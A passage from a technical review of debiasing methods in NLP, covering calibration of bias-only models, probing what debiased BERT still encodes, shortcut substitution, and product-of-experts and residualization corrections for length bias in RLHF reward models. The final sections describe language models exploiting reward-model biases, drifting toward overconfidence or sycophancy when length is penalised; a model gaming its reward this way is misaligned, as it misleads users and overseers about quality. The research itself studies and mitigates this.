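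On HANS, the product of experts gained 2.6 points with the overlap model, or about 1.6 standard errors. Temperature scaling gave 1.0 point. Differences between implementations can be just as large. When *Guide the Learner* reran Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product-of-experts code, accuracy on HANS averaged 63.6% over six runs, compared with the reported 66.3%. Xiong and colleagues also selected models on HANS itself because they had no development set. For MoCaD with the briefly trained BERT, they used the second-to-last pass over the data, after observing that MoCaD converged faster on the test than the original methods.

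The changes in MNLI accuracy agree better with the theory. For the product of experts, DRiFt and inverse reweighting, accuracy rose with the two overconfident bias-only models and fell with the underconfident one, as the second theorem predicts. In a separate test, Xiong and colleagues varied T from 0.7 to 1.5 and found that in-distribution accuracy rose as the bias-only model became less confident.

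The gains on the cue-contradicting pairs are harder to interpret. Calibration made the underconfident hypothesis-only model more confident, which pushes the main model further from the label the cue suggests. That label is wrong on every pair in this test, so a main model that predicted against the cue would also score well. On MNLI's hard subset, Dirichlet calibration changed accuracy by at most 0.5 points for any method.

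Xiong and colleagues tested the first theorem more directly by saving the Dirichlet calibrator at several stages of its training. With the product of experts, accuracy on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric fell as the calibration error of the saved versions rose. They call this proof of the theorem, but it is only supporting evidence, because the calibrator can also change the bias-only model's accuracy as it trains.

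### Learned-mixin and images

Calibration helped the learned-mixin on FEVER-Symmetric, though on the first version of the dataset the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. On HANS, temperature scaling lowered the score from 65.5% to 63.2%, and Dirichlet calibration lowered it to 62.7%. The theory doesn't cover the learned-mixin, because the gate changes the optimum.

Temperature scaling should barely affect the learned-mixin. If calibration raises b to the power 1/T, the gate can grow by a factor of T and produce the same combined prediction. The entropy penalty depends only on the gated distribution, so it doesn't prevent this. On the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric, temperature scaling changed the learned-mixin's accuracy by only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

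Calibration also did not help in image classification. Xiong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on nine classes of photographs, against a bias-only network that receives only small patches and so relies on texture. They tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that mislead standard classifiers. The product of experts scored 31.8% (± 1.9) without calibration, 31.9% with temperature scaling and 30.5% with Dirichlet calibration. They suggest that people disagree less about classes such as birds and elephants than about entailment, which would mean a higher α and a higher threshold. They report neither an ordinary baseline nor calibration errors for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the bias-only network had much calibration error to correct.

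### Other ways of scaling the probabilities

A year earlier, in their work on unnamed biases, Utama and colleagues had instead called an overconfident weak learner "particularly important" for identifying biased examples. They were comparing it with an early checkpoint whose nearly uniform predictions would have had little effect. But when Xiong and colleagues calibrated the same kind of weak learner, the product of experts scored slightly higher on HANS and 1.6 points higher on MNLI. Confidence beyond the weak learner's accuracy therefore seems to bring no benefit.

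Utama and colleagues' annealing also reduces the confidence of b, but not enough to calibrate it. If a weak learner gives its answer a probability of 0.95 but is right 65% of the time, the lowest power in their schedule, 0.8, reduces 0.95 only to 0.90. Reducing it to 0.65 would take a power of about 0.36.

Overconfidence might also explain a failed replication. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that the product of experts and debiased focal loss did not converge with a weak learner trained on a small sample. The paper suggests that the cause may be sensitivity to the choice of weak learner, but does not test whether calibration played a role.

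Raising b to a fixed exponent has the same form as temperature scaling, but it calibrates b only if the exponent is fitted to the observed label frequencies. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues instead chose their exponent by accuracy on each target dataset. Mathew raises the bias-only model's confidence to the power 1.5, but in a formula for weighting examples rather than in a product. The paper recommends a well-calibrated bias-only model but reports no calibration error for it. The weights it lists also don't match its formula. An example with a bias-only confidence of 0.38 should get about 3.5 times the weight of one with 0.87, but the weights given are 2.74 and 0.31, which differ by a factor of nearly nine.

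The best later evidence comes from question answering. Mikula and colleagues trained bias-only models on questions where a shortcut works. These models were often almost certain of their answers, but even on such questions they were right at most 59% of the time. Both the learned-mixin and confidence regularization did badly with these predictions, because they pushed the main model away from the correct answer on biased examples.

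Mikula and colleagues fixed this by compressing the bias-only probabilities into a narrower range, choosing the upper limit by the main model's in-distribution F1. This compression does not use the observed frequencies, so it is not calibration, but they regard their finding as consistent with Xiong and colleagues' argument. The best range differed between shortcuts. Their paper gives the limit for the learned-mixin as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, so it is unclear how much compression the method needed.

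## What debiased models still encode

Better scores on HANS or FEVER-Symmetric show that a main model's answers have changed, but not what has changed inside the model. The model may no longer detect the shortcut, or it may still detect it but give it less weight.

### Losses on the same examples

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues computed the cross-entropy loss of the main model and the bias-only model on every example, then measured the correlation between the two sets of losses. A high correlation means that both models tend to have high loss on the same examples, as we would expect if both rely on the shortcut. Product of experts and debiased focal loss both lowered the correlation relative to the baseline. Product of experts lowered it more on MNLI, and debiased focal loss lowered it more on HANS. In each case, the method with the lower correlation also had the higher out-of-distribution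 accuracy.

The lower correlation between the two models' losses suggests that the main model relies on the shortcut less, but the test is lenient. The product's loss already penalises the main model for agreeing with the bias-only model, so a lower correlation is close to what training optimises. A main model that reversed the shortcut would also have a low correlation, because it would do badly on the bias-aligned examples. The losses depend only on final predictions, so they don't show what the hidden layers encode.

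### Reading the shortcut from the hidden layer

Michael Mendelson and Yonatan Belinkov examined the hidden layers in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. They trained BERT with several debiasing methods, froze it, and took the vector that it passes to its final classification layer. They then trained a probe, a small linear classifier that sees only this vector, to detect one of three properties of a sentence pair:

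- every hypothesis word appears in the premise (overlap)
- the hypothesis is an unbroken run of premise words (subsequence)
- the hypothesis or claim contains a word from a list of 27 negative words (negation)

Half the pairs in each probing set had the property, so a probe that learned nothing would be right 50% of the time. The probes were already about 89% accurate on the baseline's overlap vectors, which left little room to compare models by accuracy. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also used description length to measure how easily the probe learned the property.

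Description length is the number of bits needed to send the property labels to someone who already has the vectors. The probe trains on the first 2% of the examples and predicts the labels up to the 3% mark, then trains on that 3% and predicts the next block, and so on to the end. A label to which the probe gave probability q costs −log₂ q bits, so the total is low if the probe becomes accurate and confident after few examples. Compression compares this total with the cost of sending the labels without a probe:

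compression = bits without a probe / bits with the probe

With two equally common labels, each label takes one bit to send without a probe. A compression of 3.2 therefore means 0.31 bits per label, the same as if the probe always gave the correct label a probability of 0.81. A compression of 4.0 means 0.25 bits per label, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84.

The table gives results for end-to-end product of experts with a named shortcut, as means and standard deviations over five seeds. The out-of-distribution test is the non-entailed HANS pairs for the matching heuristic, the hard subset for negation in SNLI and MNLI, or FEVER-Symmetric:

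| Training data and property | Compression, baseline | Compression, product of experts | Test accuracy, baseline | Test accuracy, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, overlap | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 38.9 ± 18.8 | 65.3 ± 4.8 |
| MNLI, subsequence | 3.2 ± 0.3 | 4.2 ± 0.5 | 6.5 ± 3.0 | 17.4 ± 1.8 |
| MNLI, negation | 2.42 ± 0.11 | 2.60 ± 0.06 | 76.7 ± 0.2 | 77.4 ± 0.5 |
| SNLI, overlap | 4.6 ± 0.4 | 4.9 ± 0.3 | 48.4 ± 6.3 | 65.0 ± 10.9 |
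| SNLI, subsequence | 5.4 ± 0.9 | 5.7 ± 0.5 | 2.4 ± 1.1 | 7.9 ± 4.4 |
| SNLI, negation | 3.48 ± 0.3 | 5.23 ± 0.2 | 80.5 ± 0.6 | 82.4 ± 0.5 |
| FEVER, negation | 2.97 ± 0.10 | 3.00 ± 0.05 | 56.0 ± 2.0 | 61.9 ± 1.6 |

In every row, the main model became more accurate on the test designed to defeat the shortcut, and average compression went up. The increase in compression is clear for overlap and subsequence in MNLI and for negation in SNLI. For overlap and subsequence in SNLI, it is within the variation between seeds. On FEVER, accuracy rose by almost 6 points while compression barely changed.

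Ordinary fine-tuning also makes the shortcut easier to extract from the model's representations. On MNLI, compression for overlap rose from 1.9 in BERT before fine-tuning to 3.2 in the baseline, a larger increase than from the baseline to the product of experts. With a frozen TinyBERT as the bias-only model, the product reached only 3.6. The comparison leaves out the product whose bias-only model was a BERT trained on a small sample; those product runs failed to converge.

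### How strong is the link?

Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that the more strongly training pushes a model towards unbiased predictions, the more its representations encode the bias. Their best evidence comes from debiased focal loss. When they strengthened the debiasing by raising the power γ from 1 to 4, compression for overlap and subsequence also rose.

The evidence across methods is weaker. The correlation between the debiased models' gains in out-of-distribution accuracy and their compression was positive for six of the seven pairs of dataset and property, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and was −0.26 for negation in MNLI. But each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level for its number of models. With seven models, the threshold is about 0.75.

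Debiasing sometimes makes a model more robust without making the shortcut easier to read. On SNLI, confidence regularization raised accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs from 48.4% to 62.0% but lowered compression from 4.6 to 4.2. Debiased focal loss with a frozen TinyBERT had a similar effect.

### Encoding a shortcut and using it

A probe shows that information is present in the vector, not that the classification layer uses it. The information might also be useful for the task. Inference depends on negation, and Mendelson and Belinkov say that more extractable bias is not necessarily a bad trait. Word overlap may be useful too. To reject "The lawyer called the judge" as a consequence of "The judge called the lawyer", a model has to detect that the two sentences contain the same words in different roles.

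A main model may also encode the shortcut because it has learned to reverse it. As shown earlier, an overconfident bias-only model or a high γ in debiased focal loss can cause this reversal, which requires the main model to detect the shortcut. This could explain why compression rose with γ, though the probing experiments don't test this explanation.

Part of the increase might not be specific to shortcuts. Mendelson and Belinkov probed the MNLI models for nine ordinary linguistic properties, such as verb tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. Average compression was slightly higher in the debiased models for all nine. For subject number, for example, it rose from 1.83 to 1.96. Most of these differences were within the variation between runs, and they were smaller than the increases for overlap.

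Debiased models almost certainly still use some of the bias information they encode. After product-of-experts training on MNLI, BERT got only 17.4% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right, answering "entailment" on the rest.

One way to separate these possibilities is to remove overlap from a set of pairs, without changing their correct labels, and measure how the predictions change. The model's probability for "entailment" should stay the same if it ignores overlap, fall if it follows the shortcut, and rise if it has learned to reverse the shortcut. A model that uses overlap only as a signal to check word order might become less accurate without shifting toward or away from "entailment".

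### Keeping the encoder fixed

Another approach is to change only how the model uses the encoding. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) includes deep feature reweighting, which freezes the encoder and retrains only the final classification layer on data with balanced groups. A probe on the encoder's output would therefore give the same result before and after retraining.

They tested this on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not. Classifiers trained on it tend to treat mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation as signs of toxicity. They scored each model by its accuracy on the worst of sixteen groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. Retraining only the last layer raised BERT's score from 59.0% to 71.8%, while product-of-experts training of the whole model raised it to 66.0%. Because retraining the last layer leaves the earlier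 layers unchanged, a model can rely much less on a shortcut on this task while encoding it exactly as before.

The same method lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new final layer can't correct for syntactic patterns spread across three labels.

*Debiasing Masks* (Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) proposes a related technique, a mask that switches off selected weights in a fine-tuned model. A developer can apply or remove the mask at test time to switch the network between biased and debiased behavior. The approach assumes that particular weights cause the bias, so an ordinary fine-tuned model already contains what it needs to make debiased predictions.

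### Removing the feature

Ravuru and Srivastava also remove features from both the internal representation and the input. For the representation, they use LEACE, a method that projects out the directions a linear classifier could use to predict a feature. When they applied it to shortcut features in BERT, MNLI accuracy fell by about 15 points. The drop could mean that BERT relied on the shortcuts, but the removed directions may also carry information that the task requires.

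Their experiment on film reviews supports the second explanation. Erasing the directions for eight groups of sentiment words lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. But when they edited those words out of the reviews while preserving the overall sentiment, the model's probabilities changed by less than one point on average. Evidently the model didn't depend on those words, and the erasure had removed much more than the words. The result comes from a single training run.

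Editing the input is more precise. For MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o propose surface patterns and write each as a short program, such as a check for whether more than half the words overlap. GPT-4o then rewrote sentence pairs to remove a pattern, and a second language model checked that the correct label still held. The researchers measured the change in the classifier's probability for the label the pattern favors.

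In ordinarily trained BERT, removing majority overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 13.2 points, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9. Nine of ten patterns had a significant effect on BERT, and six did on RoBERTa. The tenth pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplies the odds of contradiction by ten in the data. Removing it lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by an estimated 7.4 points, about as much as removing negation did. This effect was not significant, but the test had only 27 edited pairs, probably too few to show that BERT ignores the pattern.

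These effects are best read as upper limits because the edits often removed several patterns at once, and a human reviewer found that 5 of 50 edited inference pairs no longer clearly had the same label. If the classifier correctly changed its answer on one pair in ten, those changes alone could account for several points of the drop.

### Moving to another shortcut

A main model can stop using the targeted shortcut and start using another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested for this with six artificial tasks. Each dataset contained the feature that defines the task and two planted shortcuts, all independent of one another. The training methods targeted one shortcut, a particular token, while the other was hidden from them.

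In their synonym task, "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". For the token shortcut, they changed "hate" to "like" in some entailed pairs and to "love" in some others. For the hidden shortcut, they added "What we think" or "What we believe" to each sentence, using the same phrase in both for entailment and different phrases for non-entailment.

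They then measured how often BERT's prediction agreed with each shortcut. Since the features are independent, a model that ignores a shortcut should agree with it about half the time. The table gives averages over five seeds, with accuracy measured on test data that contains neither shortcut:

| Task | Token shortcut, baseline → product | Hidden shortcut, baseline → product | Accuracy, baseline → product |
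|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Compare two sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 83.0% → 80.8% |
| Check divisibility of a sum | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.99 | 49.9% → 50.0% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 70.1% |
| Logical "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 100.0% → 93.8% |
| Commonsense pronouns | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 50.6% |

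Product-of-experts training almost completely removed BERT's reliance on the token, which is stronger evidence of debiasing than a lower correlation between losses. But its reliance on the hidden shortcut rose in all six tasks. This follows from the objective, which leaves the main model to learn everything except the named shortcut, including other shortcuts. The effect was greatest on tasks that BERT hadn't learned well. On divisibility and pronouns, where its real accuracy was no better than chance, it followed the hidden shortcut almost every time.

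Reweighting also increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. Confidence regularization lowered that reliance in three of them, although the paper describes the increase as consistent.

Removing the only shortcut doesn't ensure that the model learns the task. When Ravichander and colleagues planted only the token as a shortcut, the product of experts raised accuracy on comparing two numbers from 86.7% to 95.2%, but lowered it on comparing sums from 85.3% to 69.8%. Accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed close to chance. The researchers report that their conclusions also held for DeBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT.

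These experiments show that the switch can happen, but not how often it does, because natural datasets have more shortcuts, which are rarely independent. For instance, the HANS results of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues show no clear move towards word overlap after training against the hypothesis-only shortcut. A similar side effect occurs with social stereotypes. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four mitigation techniques on ten language models and found that reducing one kind of bias often worsened others.

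Suppressing a shortcut can also change which mistakes a model makes. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared two bias-only models in the product of experts, one based on their own patterns, which include many identity terms, and one based on ten individual insult words. For each of the eight identities, BERT wrongly flagged fewer non-toxic comments but missed more toxic ones when trained with their patterns than with the insult words. They attribute this to heavier suppression of the link between identity and toxicity.

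## Product of experts in reward models, 2023 to 2026

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person has chosen the better one. They then use its scores to train a language model further, usually by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The best-known shortcut in preference data is length. People often choose the longer of two responses, and reward models learn to score long responses higher regardless of quality, a tendency called length bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used pairs from HH, Anthropic's dataset of human choices about helpful and harmless responses. The chosen response was longer in 58% of the test pairs. An ordinary reward model ranked 80.7% of the test pairs correctly, but only 56.9% of those in which the rejected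 response was longer.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures biases related to paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. These biases can do more damage in a reward model than in a classifier, because a language model trained against the reward model can learn to produce whatever raises its score.

### The pairwise loss

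Reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. Write d for the main model's reward difference and e for the bias-only model's. Choosing between two responses is a two-class problem, so the main model's probabilities are σ(d) and σ(−d), with odds of exp(d). The bias-only model's odds are exp(e). Multiplying two distributions multiplies their odds, which gives exp(d + e), so

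p̂ = σ(d + e) and L = −log σ(d + e)

The method therefore adds the reward differences of the bias-only and main models inside the sigmoid, much as DRiFt adds class scores. The class prior is not a problem here because the order of the two responses in a pair is arbitrary.

The slope of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − p̂), so 1 − p̂ sets how strongly a pair pushes the two rewards apart. For a main model that has no preference yet (d = 0), the values are:

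| Bias-only model | e | p̂ | Gradient factor, 1 − p̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Favors the chosen response | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Favors the rejected response | −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

A difference of 2 is a strong preference. If a bias-only model's only input were which response was longer, and people chose the longer one 58% of the time, its calibrated difference would be log(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32. The gradient factors would then be 0.42 and 0.58, so this model would change training only slightly. A model that also took into account how much longer the response was could be more confident on some pairs.

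### Two experts trained together

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied the product of experts to length bias in reward models. Their main expert has 7 billion parameters and their bias-only expert has 560 million. The bias-only expert doesn't receive the length as its input. It reads the same text as the main expert, and Shen and colleagues rely on three restrictions to confine it to length:

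- it is much smaller
- it has a higher learning rate, "typically three times" the main expert's according to the paper, though the listed settings differ by a factor of only 1.6
- its token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words, contain added random noise, which obscures their meaning but leaves their number unchanged

The bias-only expert is therefore a weak learner, which may pick up more than length. With 560 million parameters, it matched human choices 56.4% of the time, about as often as a rule based on length would. With 7.1 billion parameters, it matched them 66.7% of the time, so the larger version must have used some of the content.

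Shen and colleagues train both experts together instead of freezing the bias-only one. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave the bias-only branch its own loss, but here both experts share a single loss on the combined reward. Because this loss depends on σ(d + e), its gradients with respect to d and e are identical, so the loss itself doesn't assign length to the smaller expert. The division depends on which expert learns length first, and the restrictions only make the smaller one more likely to do so. After training, only the main expert supplies the rewards.

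The published objective also departs from the derivation above:

r̂(x, y) = softmax(log r_main(x, y) + log r_bias(x, y))

L = −log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻))

The first line takes logarithms of rewards, which can be negative, whereas the derivation uses log-probabilities. The formula also doesn't show which responses the softmax covers. If it covers the two responses in a pair, and the rewards replace their logarithms, the softmax already gives the chosen response a probability of σ(d + e). The loss then applies a second sigmoid to the difference between the two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the loss can't fall below 0.31.

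The second sigmoid also changes the gradients. With a neutral main model, the gradient factor is 0.25 when e is 0, 0.07 when e is 2 and 0.14 when e is −2. A pair that contradicts the bias would get a smaller gradient than a neutral pair, whereas in the derivation it gets a larger one. If the code follows the formula, the experiments tested a much weaker correction than the product of experts.

### Effects on length and quality

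Shen and colleagues trained three language models with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using either an ordinary reward model or their main expert. The table gives average response lengths on HH prompts, along with the rank correlation between reward and length:

| Language model | Length before PPO | Ordinary reward | Product of experts | Correlation, ordinary → product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
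| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 | 0.39 → 0.24 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 | 0.26 → 0.24 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 | 0.18 → 0.14 |

Only Alpaca's responses grew much longer under the ordinary reward, and the product of experts prevented more than half of that growth. Training Alpaca with the bias-only expert as the sole reward gave an average response length of 684, so the expert had evidently learned to reward length.

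Human annotators preferred responses from product-of-experts training to those from ordinary PPO 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 did so 59.6% of the time. Language models used as judges tend to favor longer responses, but the product-of-experts responses were shorter, so that bias can't explain GPT-4's preference. However, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their human evaluation used few samples, and they give no margin of error. The reward model's accuracy on human choices barely changed, from 66.9% to at most 67.5%.

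Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, tested Shen and colleagues' method on process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They sampled 16 solutions per problem, picked the one with the best score and averaged accuracy over two test sets. The solutions picked with the method were about 8% to 16% shorter than those picked with an ordinary process reward model, but not consistently more accurate. Accuracy rose from 57.9% to 59.2% when a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote the solutions, and fell from 48.2% to 46.3% and from 44.8% to 43.9% for two smaller models.

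CoLD uses the same kind of noisy bias model, but trains it to correlate with length and subtracts an explicit length penalty. It scored 61.5%, 49.3% and 45.9%, with even shorter solutions. The comparison comes from CoLD's developers, but it suggests that making the bias model noisy and small doesn't isolate length very well.

### Fitting the relation between length and reward

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their small model nothing but the length. Their method has three stages:

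1. Train an ordinary reward model, which learns the length bias.
2. Train the small model to predict the reward from the number of tokens.
3. Continue training the reward model with its usual loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its rewards and the small model's predictions. The two models take turns, switching every eight steps.

This is not a product of experts. The small model predicts the reward model's scores instead of human choices, and the penalty acts on a correlation across the batch instead of on each pair. The effect on accuracy is similar, though:

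| Reward model | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with bias fitting | 73.6 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemma2-9B, with bias fitting | 69.1 | 66.4 | 67.3 |

As with HANS, accuracy fell on bias-aligned pairs and rose on bias-conflicting ones, but here overall accuracy barely dropped. When Zhao and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses, bias fitting raised the length-adjusted win rate against a fixed reference from 68.3% to 72.6% with Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% with Gemma. They cite Shen and colleagues' method but don't test against it.

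The fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes falls slightly. A penalty proportional to length would therefore overcorrect long responses. Zhao and colleagues also question the goal of zero correlation, since people may prefer a longer response because it explains more.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights training pairs without using a bias-only model. The method estimates how giving each pair more weight would change the reward model's loss on different parts of a benchmark, then retrains the model on the reweighted pairs.

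### Correcting a finished score

Residualization removes the effect of surface features, such as length, from a score after training. An auditor fits a regression that predicts the score from those features, then subtracts the prediction. Product-of-experts training makes a related subtraction, because at its optimum d equals the true log-odds of the human choice minus e. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, tested when residualization yields a better measurement.

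Their cleanest test used 353 programming problems with four solutions each: correct or buggy, with or without added comments. Unit tests determined which solutions were correct, so the comments could not affect the label. Comments raised a public 2023 reward model's scores by 0.083 on correct code and 0.154 on buggy code. Residualization lowered both effects by about 0.12, leaving neither clearly different from zero. It changed the margin between correct and buggy code by less than 0.01.

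Before the correction, the reward model scored an uncommented correct solution above a commented buggy one only 50.7% of the time, and this rose to 58.6% afterward. But the rate at which it scored a commented correct solution above an uncommented buggy one fell from 61.5% to 55.0%. The correction reduced the effect of comments on the model's scores without making it much better at recognizing correct code.

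Correcting for length alone increased the effect of the added comments from 0.08 to 0.62 on correct code and from 0.15 to 0.68 on buggy code. The reward model gave higher scores for documentation-style comments but lower scores for a single bare comment line, so no single length variable could describe its behavior. The broader correction didn't transfer reliably to three new styles of comment. It overcorrected for one, reduced the effect of another and increased the effect of the third.

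On ordinary data with uncontrolled features, Weon and Kang found gains only on hard examples, meaning those that a surface-only predictor gets wrong. For a model that picks answer sentences in SQuAD, the chance of scoring a random correct sentence above a random incorrect one rose from 0.71 to 0.88 on the hard examples but fell from 0.93 to 0.84 overall. In a simulation, they obtained a similar gain on hard examples from a score that had no surface bias. Better performance on a hard subset, including those of SNLI and MNLI, is therefore weak evidence that a correction removed a bias.

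The correction does the most harm when quality and the surface feature are correlated. Weon and Kang sampled programming solutions so that correct ones usually had comments and buggy ones didn't. Three language-model judges showed no overall dependence on comments. Yet when comments matched correctness perfectly, residualization lowered the rate at which the judges preferred correct code by 27 to 33 percentage points, because the regression attributed their skill at recognizing correct code to the comments. The same error could occur with a bias-only model for length if better answers in the training data are usually longer.

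Weon and Kang also found little linear dependence on surface features in their four tests of current language-model judges. Four tests are too few to show how common the problem still is.

### Shifting to another bias

Removing length bias from a reward model may lead the language model to exploit a different bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) name this effect in *Reward Bias Substitution* and list Shen and colleagues' method among the corrections that target a single feature. Ravichander and colleagues found a similar shift to a hidden shortcut in BERT, but with a reward model, the language model can also generate new responses that exploit the remaining bias.

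A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each token subtracted from the reward. Between no penalty and the strongest one, average output length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both shifts.

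Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favor confident answers. The rise in confidence fits this explanation, but shorter answers could also have lowered accuracy directly. The experiment used a simple penalty, so it shows that substitution can happen but not that the product of experts causes it.

Standard reward-model benchmarks can't detect substitution, where the language model shifts to another bias, because they score a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four cases that have the same reward model, correction and benchmark data, but different starting language models. After training, the correction succeeds in the first case. In the second, quality improves but the model shifts to another bias. In the third, the model shifts and quality doesn't improve. In the fourth, quality falls without a shift.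 Every benchmark score is identical across the four cases, even if the benchmark uses the true quality of each response.

They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. It reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models favored shorter ones after the correction, and three of those four did so more strongly than they had originally favored either longer or shorter ones.

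Lamparth and colleagues recommend training at least two different language models against the corrected reward, or using it to pick the best of several responses from each. They recommend then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution. Adding a bias-only model for each known bias wouldn't remove the need for this test, since the language model could still exploit an unlisted bias. Shen and colleagues trained language models against their corrected reward, but they measured length and overall preference, not confidence or sycophancy.
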